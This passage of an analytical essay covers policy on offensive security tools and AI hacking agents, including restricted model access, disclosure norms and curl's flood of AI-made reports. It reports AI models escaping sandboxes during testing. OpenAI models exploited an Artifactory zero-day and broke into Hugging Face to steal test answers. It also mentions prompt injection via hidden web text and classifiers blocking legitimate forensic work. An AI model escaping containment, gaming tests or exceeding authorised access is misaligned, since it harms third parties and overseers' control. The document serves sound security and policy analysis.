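Some researchers objected that GitHub hosted many exploits for other companies' products but had removed this one, which targeted a product of its owner, Microsoft. Others thought the removal was reasonable because so many servers were still exposed. Microsoft counted a little over 100,000 vulnerable servers on 9 March and about 82,000 on 12 March, so their owners were fixing about 6,000 a day. For each day that the removal delayed an unskilled attacker, about 6,000 fewer servers would have been vulnerable to that attacker.

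The removal may not have delayed attackers much. The security company ESET had already seen at least ten groups exploiting the flaws, and other working code appeared within days. The removal also took the code away from defenders who wanted to test their servers.

GitHub asked for comments on its rules and in June 2021 published a new policy that explicitly allows exploits and other dual-use security research. The policy forbids using GitHub itself to deliver malware or run an attack. During widespread abuse of that kind, GitHub may restrict even dual-use material, preferably by requiring visitors to log in, and authors can appeal. Jang's code would probably stay up today, because nobody was using GitHub to deliver the attacks on Exchange.

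### Bad ideas and bad execution

One way to separate the two kinds of failure is to ask whether a well-run version of the same restriction would also have failed. The first Wassenaar text was badly executed. It was meant to stop spyware sales, but its definition also covered bug reports. Member states largely corrected it four years later without giving up the aim. GitHub had no clear rule for its removal, and its owner had an interest in the outcome. A better policy has since dealt with the first problem. Fortra could have given Microsoft a copy. It could also have gone to court years earlier, since criminals had been using pirated copies since the mid-2010s.

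Better vetting would not have stopped criminals from getting Cobalt Strike, however. It might have caught the company that bought a licence for Conti, but it could not have ensured that every honest customer kept every copy safe for a decade. Any seller who tries to control a program after shipping it to customers faces this problem. A tool that stays on its owner's machines avoids it unless someone steals the tool, as happened to the NSA and FireEye.

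Keeping an unpatched flaw secret leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it. Every Windows user would have faced this risk even if the NSA had never lost EternalBlue. Keeping a control framework private does not leave users exposed in this way, so the history of EternalBlue is a much stronger argument against hoarding zero-days than against restricting tools in general.

All four kinds of restriction are less effective when attackers can switch to another program. A seller, court or website can make one program harder to get, but this reduces attacks only if the next best program is noticeably worse or more expensive. In 2026, the next best alternative to Cobalt Strike was free and already popular with criminals. The same restrictions would have achieved more against a tool with no public equivalent, provided its owner had prevented copies from leaking.

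## Where AI agents differ from earlier tools

A conventional tool does what its code specifies. Anyone who can read a Metasploit module can tell which flaw it exploits, and running it twice against the same machine normally gives the same result. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so its code reveals much less. Happe and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance what such an agent will do, how far the effects will reach, or who will use it. They accept that earlier tools had each of these uncertainties separately, but claim that no earlier kind of offensive tool had all three.

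| Hard to know in advance | Earlier tool | What limited that tool | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Fuzzers, which feed a program random or malformed input to make it crash | They needed serious equipment and produced only lists of crashes | The model may take different steps each time and give a made-up reason afterwards |
| Impact | Nessus in a power plant, where a mere scan can upset fragile machinery | Few people can reach the plant's network, and testers follow agreed rules | The agent has no fixed target, and hidden text on a web page can redirect it to attack someone else |
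| Users | Metasploit | It covers a curated set of exploits, and the user picks the target | An untrained person can give orders in plain English |

On this account, the combination matters because one limit can make up for the lack of another. A fuzzer, for example, behaves unpredictably, but someone still has to turn a crash it finds into an exploit.

Some earlier tools do not fit the table neatly. Free fuzzers have run on ordinary computers for more than a decade, so their use was not limited to a small group. AutoSploit, a free program from January 2018, collected addresses from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and ran Metasploit's exploits against them. Its user needed little skill and might not know whose machines they were attacking. Earlier tools had already combined two of the properties. But AutoSploit could use only flaws for which somebody had written a module,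 and owners who had patched those flaws were safe from it. An agent that finds new flaws removes that protection, so the claim about all three properties together still seems right.

The properties are related, although Happe and colleagues call them independent. They explain an agent's open-ended impact partly by its unpredictable behaviour, and their best example involves both. During tests of hacking skill, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their isolated environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The OpenAI agent was supposed to solve a puzzle but instead attacked the systems that held the answer.

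The change in who uses these tools may matter most for crime. Litvak's advice to make tools more complicated would do little now, because an agent can operate a complicated tool for its user.

### Reading the code and running the agent

People who published exploits on Bugtraq could say that readers were able to check them. Suppose Waypoint, the hypothetical program that spreads through a network using stolen passwords, is rebuilt as an agent. Its scaffold is still readable, but consists largely of instructions to the model. Nobody can work out from the model's weights what it will do on a particular network, so a reviewer has to run the agent and watch what it does.

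If the new Waypoint leaves the permitted network in one run out of 1,000, a reviewer who runs it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The reviewer would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching the problem, and would have to start again if a user then connected a different model. Fixing the model's random choices would make each run repeatable, but the reviewer would still have to do the run to learn the result. Open weights help because anyone can repeat the tests on an identical copy, while the provider of a hosted model can change it without notice.

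This weakens the case for full disclosure. Administrators could learn from a Bugtraq post which service to switch off, whereas a hospital learns from a published agent only that somebody might now find a flaw. Coordinated disclosure still works for each flaw an agent finds, and Happe and colleagues think researchers should give vendors the same notice however they found it. The developer could also run the agent on important software before release and report the results. But the developer has no single fix to wait for before releasing the agent. Axios reported a two-week delay for GLM-5.3's weights. A vendor told of a flaw on the first day of that delay would still have had 76 of the usual 90 days left to fix it when the weights came out.

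Precaution is also harder to apply because an agent can improve after publication. Researchers who built hacking agents often defended publishing them by arguing that the prototypes worked too badly to help real attackers. After stronger models appeared around November 2025, one such agent, Cochise, reportedly had success rates 16 to 25 times as high. An improvement of that size would raise a 2% success rate to between 32% and 50%.

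### How much ability lies in the scaffold

Whether publishing an agent adds much to this danger depends on how much of the agent's ability comes from the scaffold. On a standard software repair test, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, with its weights unchanged, scored 62.4% with the company's own scaffold and 26% with an open-source one.

Niels Provos, a security researcher, makes a similar point about hacking in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026). He built a workflow on IronCurtain, his open-source framework, and ran it with older commercial models and with GLM 5.1, an open-weight predecessor of GLM-5.3. The workflow found new zero-days and a 1998 OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic had presented as a leading discovery by Mythos Preview. Provos explains in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* that he had added the faulty code to OpenBSD himself. The new zero-days are better evidence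 for his view because he already knew about the OpenBSD flaw.

The model still has to be good enough. A smaller model that Provos tried could not run the workflow. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* reports that a small open-weight model on a laptop produced about as many findings in two applications as leading hosted models, but only with the right scaffold. The number of findings is a limited measure, because many can be trivial or wrong. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an attempt in which several weaker models found neither of two flaws, and mostly failed even after researchers pointed them to the right function.

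A good scaffold therefore seems to improve an adequate model's results, but not to make up for a lack of ability on the hardest flaws. Restricting the strongest models can still prevent some attacks, though fewer than tests of the models with poor scaffolds would suggest. Withholding a scaffold probably achieves less, because other people can write one. Cloudflare, for example, began its system for finding flaws with about 450 lines of instructions and added more elaborate software later.

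### A safeguard that a later model defeats

Happe and colleagues use a thought experiment to ask what an agent's maker is responsible for. In it, the maker builds the best available safeguards into the agent to stop it attacking systems outside the agreed scope. Later the user connects a newer model, or the provider upgrades the old one. The tool has not changed, but the new model can get around the safeguards in a way nobody could reasonably have predicted.

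The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a principle of *distributed moral responsibility* for harms that result from many actions, none of them good or bad in itself. By default, everyone who helped cause the outcome bears full responsibility for it, whatever they intended. On this principle, the tool-maker is responsible, along with the user and the model's provider. Happe and colleagues object that this backdates the tool-maker's accountability to a time when they could neither foresee nor prevent the harm. They accept that the tool-maker contributed to the harm, but think that contribution is a poor basis for blame.

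The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Floridi based the principle partly on strict liability, the legal rule that can make a company pay for harm even if it took all reasonable care. Likewise, a tool-maker can have a duty to warn users and repair the agent without having done anything wrong. The principle also fits accidents better than crimes. An honest tester does nothing wrong by starting an agent that accidentally enters a neighbour's network, but a criminal who orders an attack on a hospital does. The duty Miller describes, not to supply the means to do great harm, is more relevant to the criminal's case.

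Much also depends on the assumption that nobody could have foreseen the problem, which was reasonable for a prototype in 2023 but is much less so now. Cloudflare advises developers of such systems to make them work with any model "from day one" because the scaffold will outlast the model. A developer who follows this advice expects users to change models and can expect later models to be more capable.

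The author still cannot predict exactly how a later model will defeat a safeguard, but the law often doesn't require that much foresight. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. An eight-year-old boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, even though the explosion was not. By analogy, an author who can foresee that some later model will escape the agent's limits should plan for it.

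Happe and colleagues suggest that authors test an agent with at least two models, so that others can tell the scaffold's contribution from the model's, and name the exact versions. They also suggest publishing a list of what the scaffold refuses to do and what it cannot reliably prevent. Requiring a person to approve each step would restrain only honest users, since a criminal would approve every step.

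### Do the norms for software flaws transfer?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers against copying publication norms from software security. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Its critics borrowed from software security too. Two Brown University students who rebuilt the model and published their version compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the delay before disclosing a software flaw, which is often about one month.

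Shevlane and Dafoe reply that publishing software flaws often helps defenders for reasons specific to software, which may not be true in other fields. The table lists their main factors and applies them to today's hacking agents in the last column.

| Factor | Software flaw | AI research in 2020 | Hacking agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because there is a constant supply of flaws | Some states might, but few outsiders would have the original ideas | They can get a scaffold, but not always the best model |
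| Can attackers apply it? | Easily, if someone supplies an exploit | It depends on whether researchers publish a paper, code or weights | Yes, because the agent does most of the work |
| Would defenders get it anyway? | Often not, because a program can hide many flaws | Large technology companies might | Large companies can; volunteers may need help |
| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Often not, because misuse exploits social habits | There is for each flaw found, but not for the ability to find more |
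| Does the defence spread easily? | Often through automatic updates | No, because people have to change how they behave | Through the same updates, but with many more to install |

Their main reason for caution was that a defence might not be available, which is less of a concern with hacking agents than with the research they were discussing. One of their examples was a gang that faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. An agent that breaks into a server, however, exploits a flaw that someone can patch. In this respect, the older norms fit hacking agents better than they fitted GPT-2.

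The ability to apply published knowledge has changed in the other direction. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps actors in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a discovery but could not have made it themselves. If everyone who can discover a method can also use it, an actor's gain from publication is the probability that they can use the method once it is published, minus the probability that they would have discovered it alone.

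Suppose the chance of discovering a method is 95% for a state agency, 10% for a criminal group and zero for a novice. A research paper might raise their chances of using it to 99%, 50% and 1%, which are gains of 4, 40 and 1 percentage points. An agent that carries out the method might raise them to 99%, 95% and 80%, which are gains of 4, 85 and 80 points. These invented figures illustrate how an agent can greatly raise the chances of people whom a paper would barely have helped.

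Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that publication does no harm if someone else will soon publish the same thing. Every researcher could say this, so they want each one to ask what the whole field should do. That rule is sensible for a handful of companies that could agree to hold back a model and keep to the agreement. It is less convincing for scaffolds, which thousands of people can write. If one author withholds a scaffold while others publish theirs, the only effect may be to make it harder for defenders to choose a good one.

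Their list also includes the number of people available to work on a defence, a factor that has become much more important since 2020. They observed that software patches are often easy to create. That is still true of many individual patches, but maintainers now receive so many reports that they struggle to assess them all.

### Too many reports for curl

Curl, a free program for transferring data over networks, has perhaps thirty billion installations. In April 2019 the project began paying rewards for vulnerability reports, which led to 87 confirmed flaws and cost just over $100,000. In most years more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, because many people submitted flaws that AI models had made up.

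According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, curl's founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried several ways to curb a rise in bug reports. He asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts. In January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports. Similar programmes for Ruby, Node and Rails had not seen a comparable rise, so curl's experience was not typical at that time.

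The made-up reports nearly disappeared that spring, and accurate ones took their place. Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that the hundreds of reports from the previous few months all involved AI in some way. In September 2025, the project was getting three or four reports a week, which went to a security team of seven (Stenberg, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, 2025). For several days in October 2026, it received about ten a day, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and better reports take longer. At four hours per report, ten reports a day would take each of the seven people 40 hours a week.

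Many of the reports describe real bugs that are not vulnerabilities. On 5 November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it described. The project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the number confirmed. AI can also do much better when skilled people check its work. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities in about a year.

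Stenberg thinks other people would probably have found the scanner's 45 problems if Anthropic had not. In his October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he also listed duplicate reports as a problem and attributed them to several people running the same tools. This is further evidence that people now rediscover flaws in closely studied software more often than Herr and colleagues found in 2017.

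Vulnerability reports have increased beyond curl. Happe and colleagues report that March and April 2026 brought more CVE numbers than any earlier months since the system began in 1999. The maintainers of the Linux kernel attributed their increase to better reports and acknowledged AI's part in it. Mozilla fixed far more flaws in Firefox after it began using Mythos Preview. Most of the flaws existed before anyone reported them, so the increase does not mean that software has become less safe. But there are now more patches for owners to install and for attackers to study.

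On 26 October 2026 the curl project began asking people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) attributes the change entirely to the number of reports. The project could not ignore minor flaws, because a finder who appeals can get a CVE number from someone else. Stenberg hopes outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes. Researchers already use AI to search each published fix for related mistakes, and under the new policy they can do so before the release. He admits that attackers will also have slightly longer to exploit the flaws.

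Over 90% of curl's reports in recent years were below high severity, so most of its flaws now go through something close to full disclosure. Bugtraq's users gave a different reason for full disclosure. They wanted to pressure vendors who were ignoring them, while curl's maintainers were already working as fast as they could.

The project still keeps serious flaws private. In October it fixed its first high-severity vulnerability in three years. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), published a week before the fix, gave the flaw's CVE number and the release date but not the details. The project had brought the release forward and warned Linux distributors and paying customers in advance.

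## Restricted access to AI models with strong hacking skills

The companies that build the strongest AI models have to decide who can use them to find serious software flaws, much as curl's maintainers can decide who hears about such a flaw before everyone else. Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted their most permissive hacking models to users they have vetted.

### Structured, staged and differential access

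Toby Shevlane, who had warned with Dafoe against copying publication norms from software security, proposed *structured access* in a 2022 paper of that name. Under this approach, the developer hosts the model, so users cannot copy or alter it and the developer can limit what they do with it. Fortra decides once whether to sell Cobalt Strike to a buyer, whereas a developer using structured access can decide whether to fulfil each request. It can serve people it has never checked if it can recognise and refuse harmful requests.

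*Staged release* delays access to a model but normally ends with everyone having it, whereas Fortra never planned to give Cobalt Strike to everyone. OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave others time to study the smaller versions and prepare for the full model.

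*Differential access* means distributing a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Its advocates suggest promoting low-risk capabilities to everyone, checking the identity of people who want riskier ones, and giving the most dangerous ones only to a handful of defenders. A seller who vets buyers only has to keep criminals out, but a developer pursuing differential access also has to reach defenders who would not have applied, for instance by paying their costs. The organisations that most need help can be the least able to keep a powerful model secure, so a water company with one overworked technician might do better if a skilled firm used the model on its behalf.

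### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in early April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic gave them $100 million in credits to use the model and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. The model's hacking skills came from general training in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for security work. A developer can therefore face the decision of whether to restrict access to a model without having intended to build a hacking tool.

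Partners ran the model on their own code, checked what it found, and often used it to write the patches. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations for which an attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

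A week later the company released one model in two forms. Approved Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the public got Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation with Fable and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to also block many harmless requests, because a request that looks slightly suspicious is occasionally part of an attack.

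Suppose an AI model receives 10,000 security requests a day and 100 of them are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 10% of the honest ones lets through five malicious requests and refuses 990 honest ones. A stricter filter that catches 99% but blocks 40% of the honest requests would stop four more malicious requests and refuse 2,970 more honest ones. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer would want to know who is asking. If it can identify most of the honest users, it can relax the filter for them and keep it strict for unidentified users.

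In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program, a larger program it had been running in parallel. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks |
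| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| What they must show | Identity and a description of their work | Also a record of security testing, such as accreditation or certified staff | Also authority to test such systems, and what Red Team Access prevents them from doing |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None, because the US government takes part in each review |

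An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations attest that they protect their accounts in certain ways, and those that want to write exploits must also attest that they run background checks and use company-controlled devices. An attestation is only a promise, so a careless organisation could still get in. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login methods for Defense Access and refuse the long-lived digital keys that programs use to connect to the model.

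The conditions are easier for small consultancies to meet than MDSec's minimum order for Nighthawk. A testing firm without accreditation can qualify if it has been in business for a year, advertises its testing services, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. It needs separate approval to use the model for clients, who may see the finished report but may not use the model. A village school could therefore benefit through a local consultant, as in the fairness argument for public tools, but only if the consultant got approval.

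Anthropic normally keeps what users send to its Mythos models, and the replies, for 30 days to look for misuse. At every access level, it forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. It can narrow or withdraw anyone's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### OpenAI's trusted access

Anthropic had withheld a whole model, whereas OpenAI gave everyone access to its general models and relaxed their refusals for people it had verified. When it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, OpenAI offered defenders $10 million in credits and kept its bans on stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission.

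By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a proof-of-concept exploit and offered harmless alternatives, such as a program that checks which version is installed. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is meant for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing, wrote a program for attacking live targets and tested it on the local practice server.

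OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking. The company first gave access to defenders of critical infrastructure, and added stricter identity checks, closer monitoring and limits on approved uses. OpenAI announced that it had also given the preceding model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, to test its abilities and safeguards.

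In August OpenAI divided access under its Daybreak programme into a Blue level for general defence and a Red level for confirming exploits and advanced research. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login, compared with 2% for the Blue version and 95% for the Red level's GPT-5.6-Cyber. A penetration tester who passed OpenAI's basic checks and joined Blue would therefore have gained very little for this kind of work, though Blue users could still get help with more routine defence.

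Both companies still restrict their most permissive models in December 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, and *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. This would help honest testers avoid accidents but would not stop someone who sets limits that allow a crime. OpenAI now also offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak*.

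### What the restricted models have done

AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. The model completed all 32 in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 65%. The network also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result is good evidence that the model can complete a long attack, but not that it could do so unnoticed. Even a modest success rate would be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. At 30%, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success, though on a real network the failed attempts might alert someone.

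Mozilla, which had early use of the model, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, nearly 20 times its 2025 monthly average of 21.5. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* credits Mythos Preview with finding 271 Firefox vulnerabilities. If Mozilla fixed all of those in April, they made up 64% of that month's fixes. Nobody knows how many of the 423 bugs an attacker would have found or been able to use. Mozilla is an unusually favourable case because it can write a patch itself and send it straight to users' browsers.

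Other organisations had more trouble. By June, Glasswing's partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but Anthropic said then that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. By October, the project had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). That total may include minor flaws, so it does not show a tenfold increase. Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also see repair as the main obstacle.

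A flaw that a partner has found but not fixed is still there when attackers get a similar model. Suppose a company finds 1,000 flaws in the first month and can repair 100 a month. After six months, 400 remain. Finding another 1,000 would not make its customers any safer by then, but repairing 200 a month would clear the original list in five months. Credits for running a model help with finding flaws, but they help less with paying the people who decide whether a report is right and whether a patch will break something else.

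### Objections to the restrictions

Critics can point out that Anthropic's lead was very short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April, and The Decoder reported in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber performed about as well as Mythos on tests of hacking skill. OpenAI had changed the Cyber model's willingness to help more than its ability, so the public GPT-5.5 probably had much the same skills but refused more requests. Anthropic also cut short its own period of exclusive access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company went from considering every existing safeguard inadequate to releasing a public version in less than three months.

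Restriction can still work if every developer with a comparable model restricts it too, and in this case OpenAI did. An attacker who wanted a permissive version had to deceive one of the two companies or get past the safeguards on a public model. This protection lasts only until someone releases a similar model without restrictions. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, and open-weight developers are also some months behind the leaders. Whether defenders can do enough in that time depends largely on how quickly they patch.

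Another complaint is that the companies chose large American firms. Every Glasswing partner named above is American, and most are among the richest companies in the world. Anthropic can reply that billions of people use code these firms maintain, so a patch from Microsoft also protects a clinic in Kenya. This is a good reason to start with them, but their patches won't fix mistakes in the clinic's own settings or flaws in a program that only local companies use.

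The schemes have since broadened. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access in the June expansion. The telecoms group BT became the first British company to join, according to Telecompaper's *BT becomes first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. Individual researchers can now apply too, but only for Defense Access, which does not cover writing exploits. For access that does, independent researchers like the volunteers who posted to Bugtraq would have to join a company first.

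The developers also make money from choosing who gets access. Credits introduce customers to a product they may later pay for, and cost the company less than their face value because the company sets the price. Security firms with access can sell services that their rivals cannot match, and Axios called the two developers "cybersecurity's kingmakers" in a headline. OpenAI lets companies including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco build its models into their products.

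However, restriction also costs developers money, since they could sell an unrestricted model to many more people. Restricting access has not kept prices up either. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text) and $125 per million tokens of output, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, a fall of 68%. A commercial motive is a reason not to leave the judgement entirely to the seller, though it does not make the restrictions wrong. Published conditions for access help, because applicants can see which one they failed. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can try again after seven days, but Anthropic also judges the new application.

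Outsiders may still gain access to a restricted model. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. Unlike someone with a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike, an intruder using another person's account loses the model once Anthropic closes the account, but can keep whatever the model has already produced. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour, so an intruder could do lasting harm before anyone closed the account.

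### The Hugging Face intrusion

Vetting customers also doesn't prevent accidents inside the company that built the model. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download.

OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype, could hack. To measure the most they could do, it had reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers that protect its public service. The test environment was meant to cut the models off from the internet, and they could install software only through Artifactory, a program that stored approved packages. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw (a zero-day) in Artifactory, used it to reach the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers. They then used stolen credentials and more zero-days to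 get the answers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the company's own account of the break-in, written before it knew who was responsible. Someone had uploaded a malicious dataset that ran commands on the machine processing it. The intruder collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face spotted the break-in partly by using a language model to sort its security alerts. It then closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets but had not tampered with its public models and datasets.

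The staff had to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 events. They first gave it to leading models through commercial services, whose safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. So they ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the sequence of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours and estimated that the work would usually have taken days.

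OpenAI's later technical report makes it possible to put the two accounts together.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | OpenAI's models get around the controls and reach the internet |
| 11–13 | They break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own network |
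| 20 | OpenAI connects that activity with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The Record asked whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not turned to an open-weight model. OpenAI's technical report suggests it probably would have, since its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. But that was 11 days after the models escaped, and Hugging Face had already contained the break-in by itself.

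Hugging Face complained that its own investigators were blocked while the attacker followed no usage policy, but stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to trusted access. If Hugging Face had joined beforehand, its analysis might have passed the safeguards, because OpenAI permits malware analysis under trusted access. An organisation that applies only after a break-in may get its answer too late. Even a two-day wait, Anthropic's target for Defense Access, would have lasted most of the time the intruders spent inside Hugging Face's systems.

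Using GLM-5.2 also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials within Hugging Face, an advantage it would have had even if approval had been faster. Investigators using a hosted model have to send such material to another company, in this case possibly the one whose models had carried out the attack. Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to test, before they need it, a capable model that they can run themselves. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but the advice is sound for any organisation with the hardware and staff to follow it.

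The incident is a good argument for having some capable open-weight models, but a weaker one for releasing the most dangerous ones. Reading a log of an attack takes less skill than carrying one out, and GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the log without being the best model available. The attackers were also models whose usual safeguards OpenAI had itself removed, not criminals who had got past a company's checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to real systems, and a fourth in which one took unauthorised actions online during testing by AISI.

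### The export order of June 2026

A developer can also lose control over who may use its model. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The government had reportedly learned of a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

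The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company argued that no developer could make safeguards perfect and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

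Approved American defenders were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. Constantin (2026), in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, reports that the Commerce Secretary approved this on 26 June, two weeks after the order, while Fable 5 remained restricted. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access for the remaining Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

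Anthropic had by then trained a stricter classifier, which also refused harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to important new models for testing, prompt warnings about serious failures of its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging such failures. One proposed criterion is how much a user gains beyond what existing tools offer, which is the same measure as marginal uplift.

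There is a reasonable case for letting a government intervene, because it may know about threats that a company doesn't, and a company that has just launched a product is a poor judge of whether to withdraw it. But nationality is a bad test of who will misuse a model. If enforced as written, the order would have shut out a vetted engineer at BT and let an American criminal keep using Fable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Such checks might make a future order less disruptive for Americans, but foreign defenders would still lose access.

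The order worked because Anthropic, unlike the developer of an open-weight model, could switch its models off. This ability is useful if a model proves more dangerous than its developer thought, but it is a serious drawback for a foreign hospital or power company that depends on one. The US government now regularly helps decide who gets Specialized Access, so even a defender whom Anthropic trusts may need government approval to test a power grid.

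## Open-weight models and open-source hacking agents

An order like the one of June 2026 could not have switched off an open-weight model, because nobody can take the model away from people who already have it. Supporters of open release value this protection for defenders, while opponents object that it also covers attackers.

### What only open weights provide

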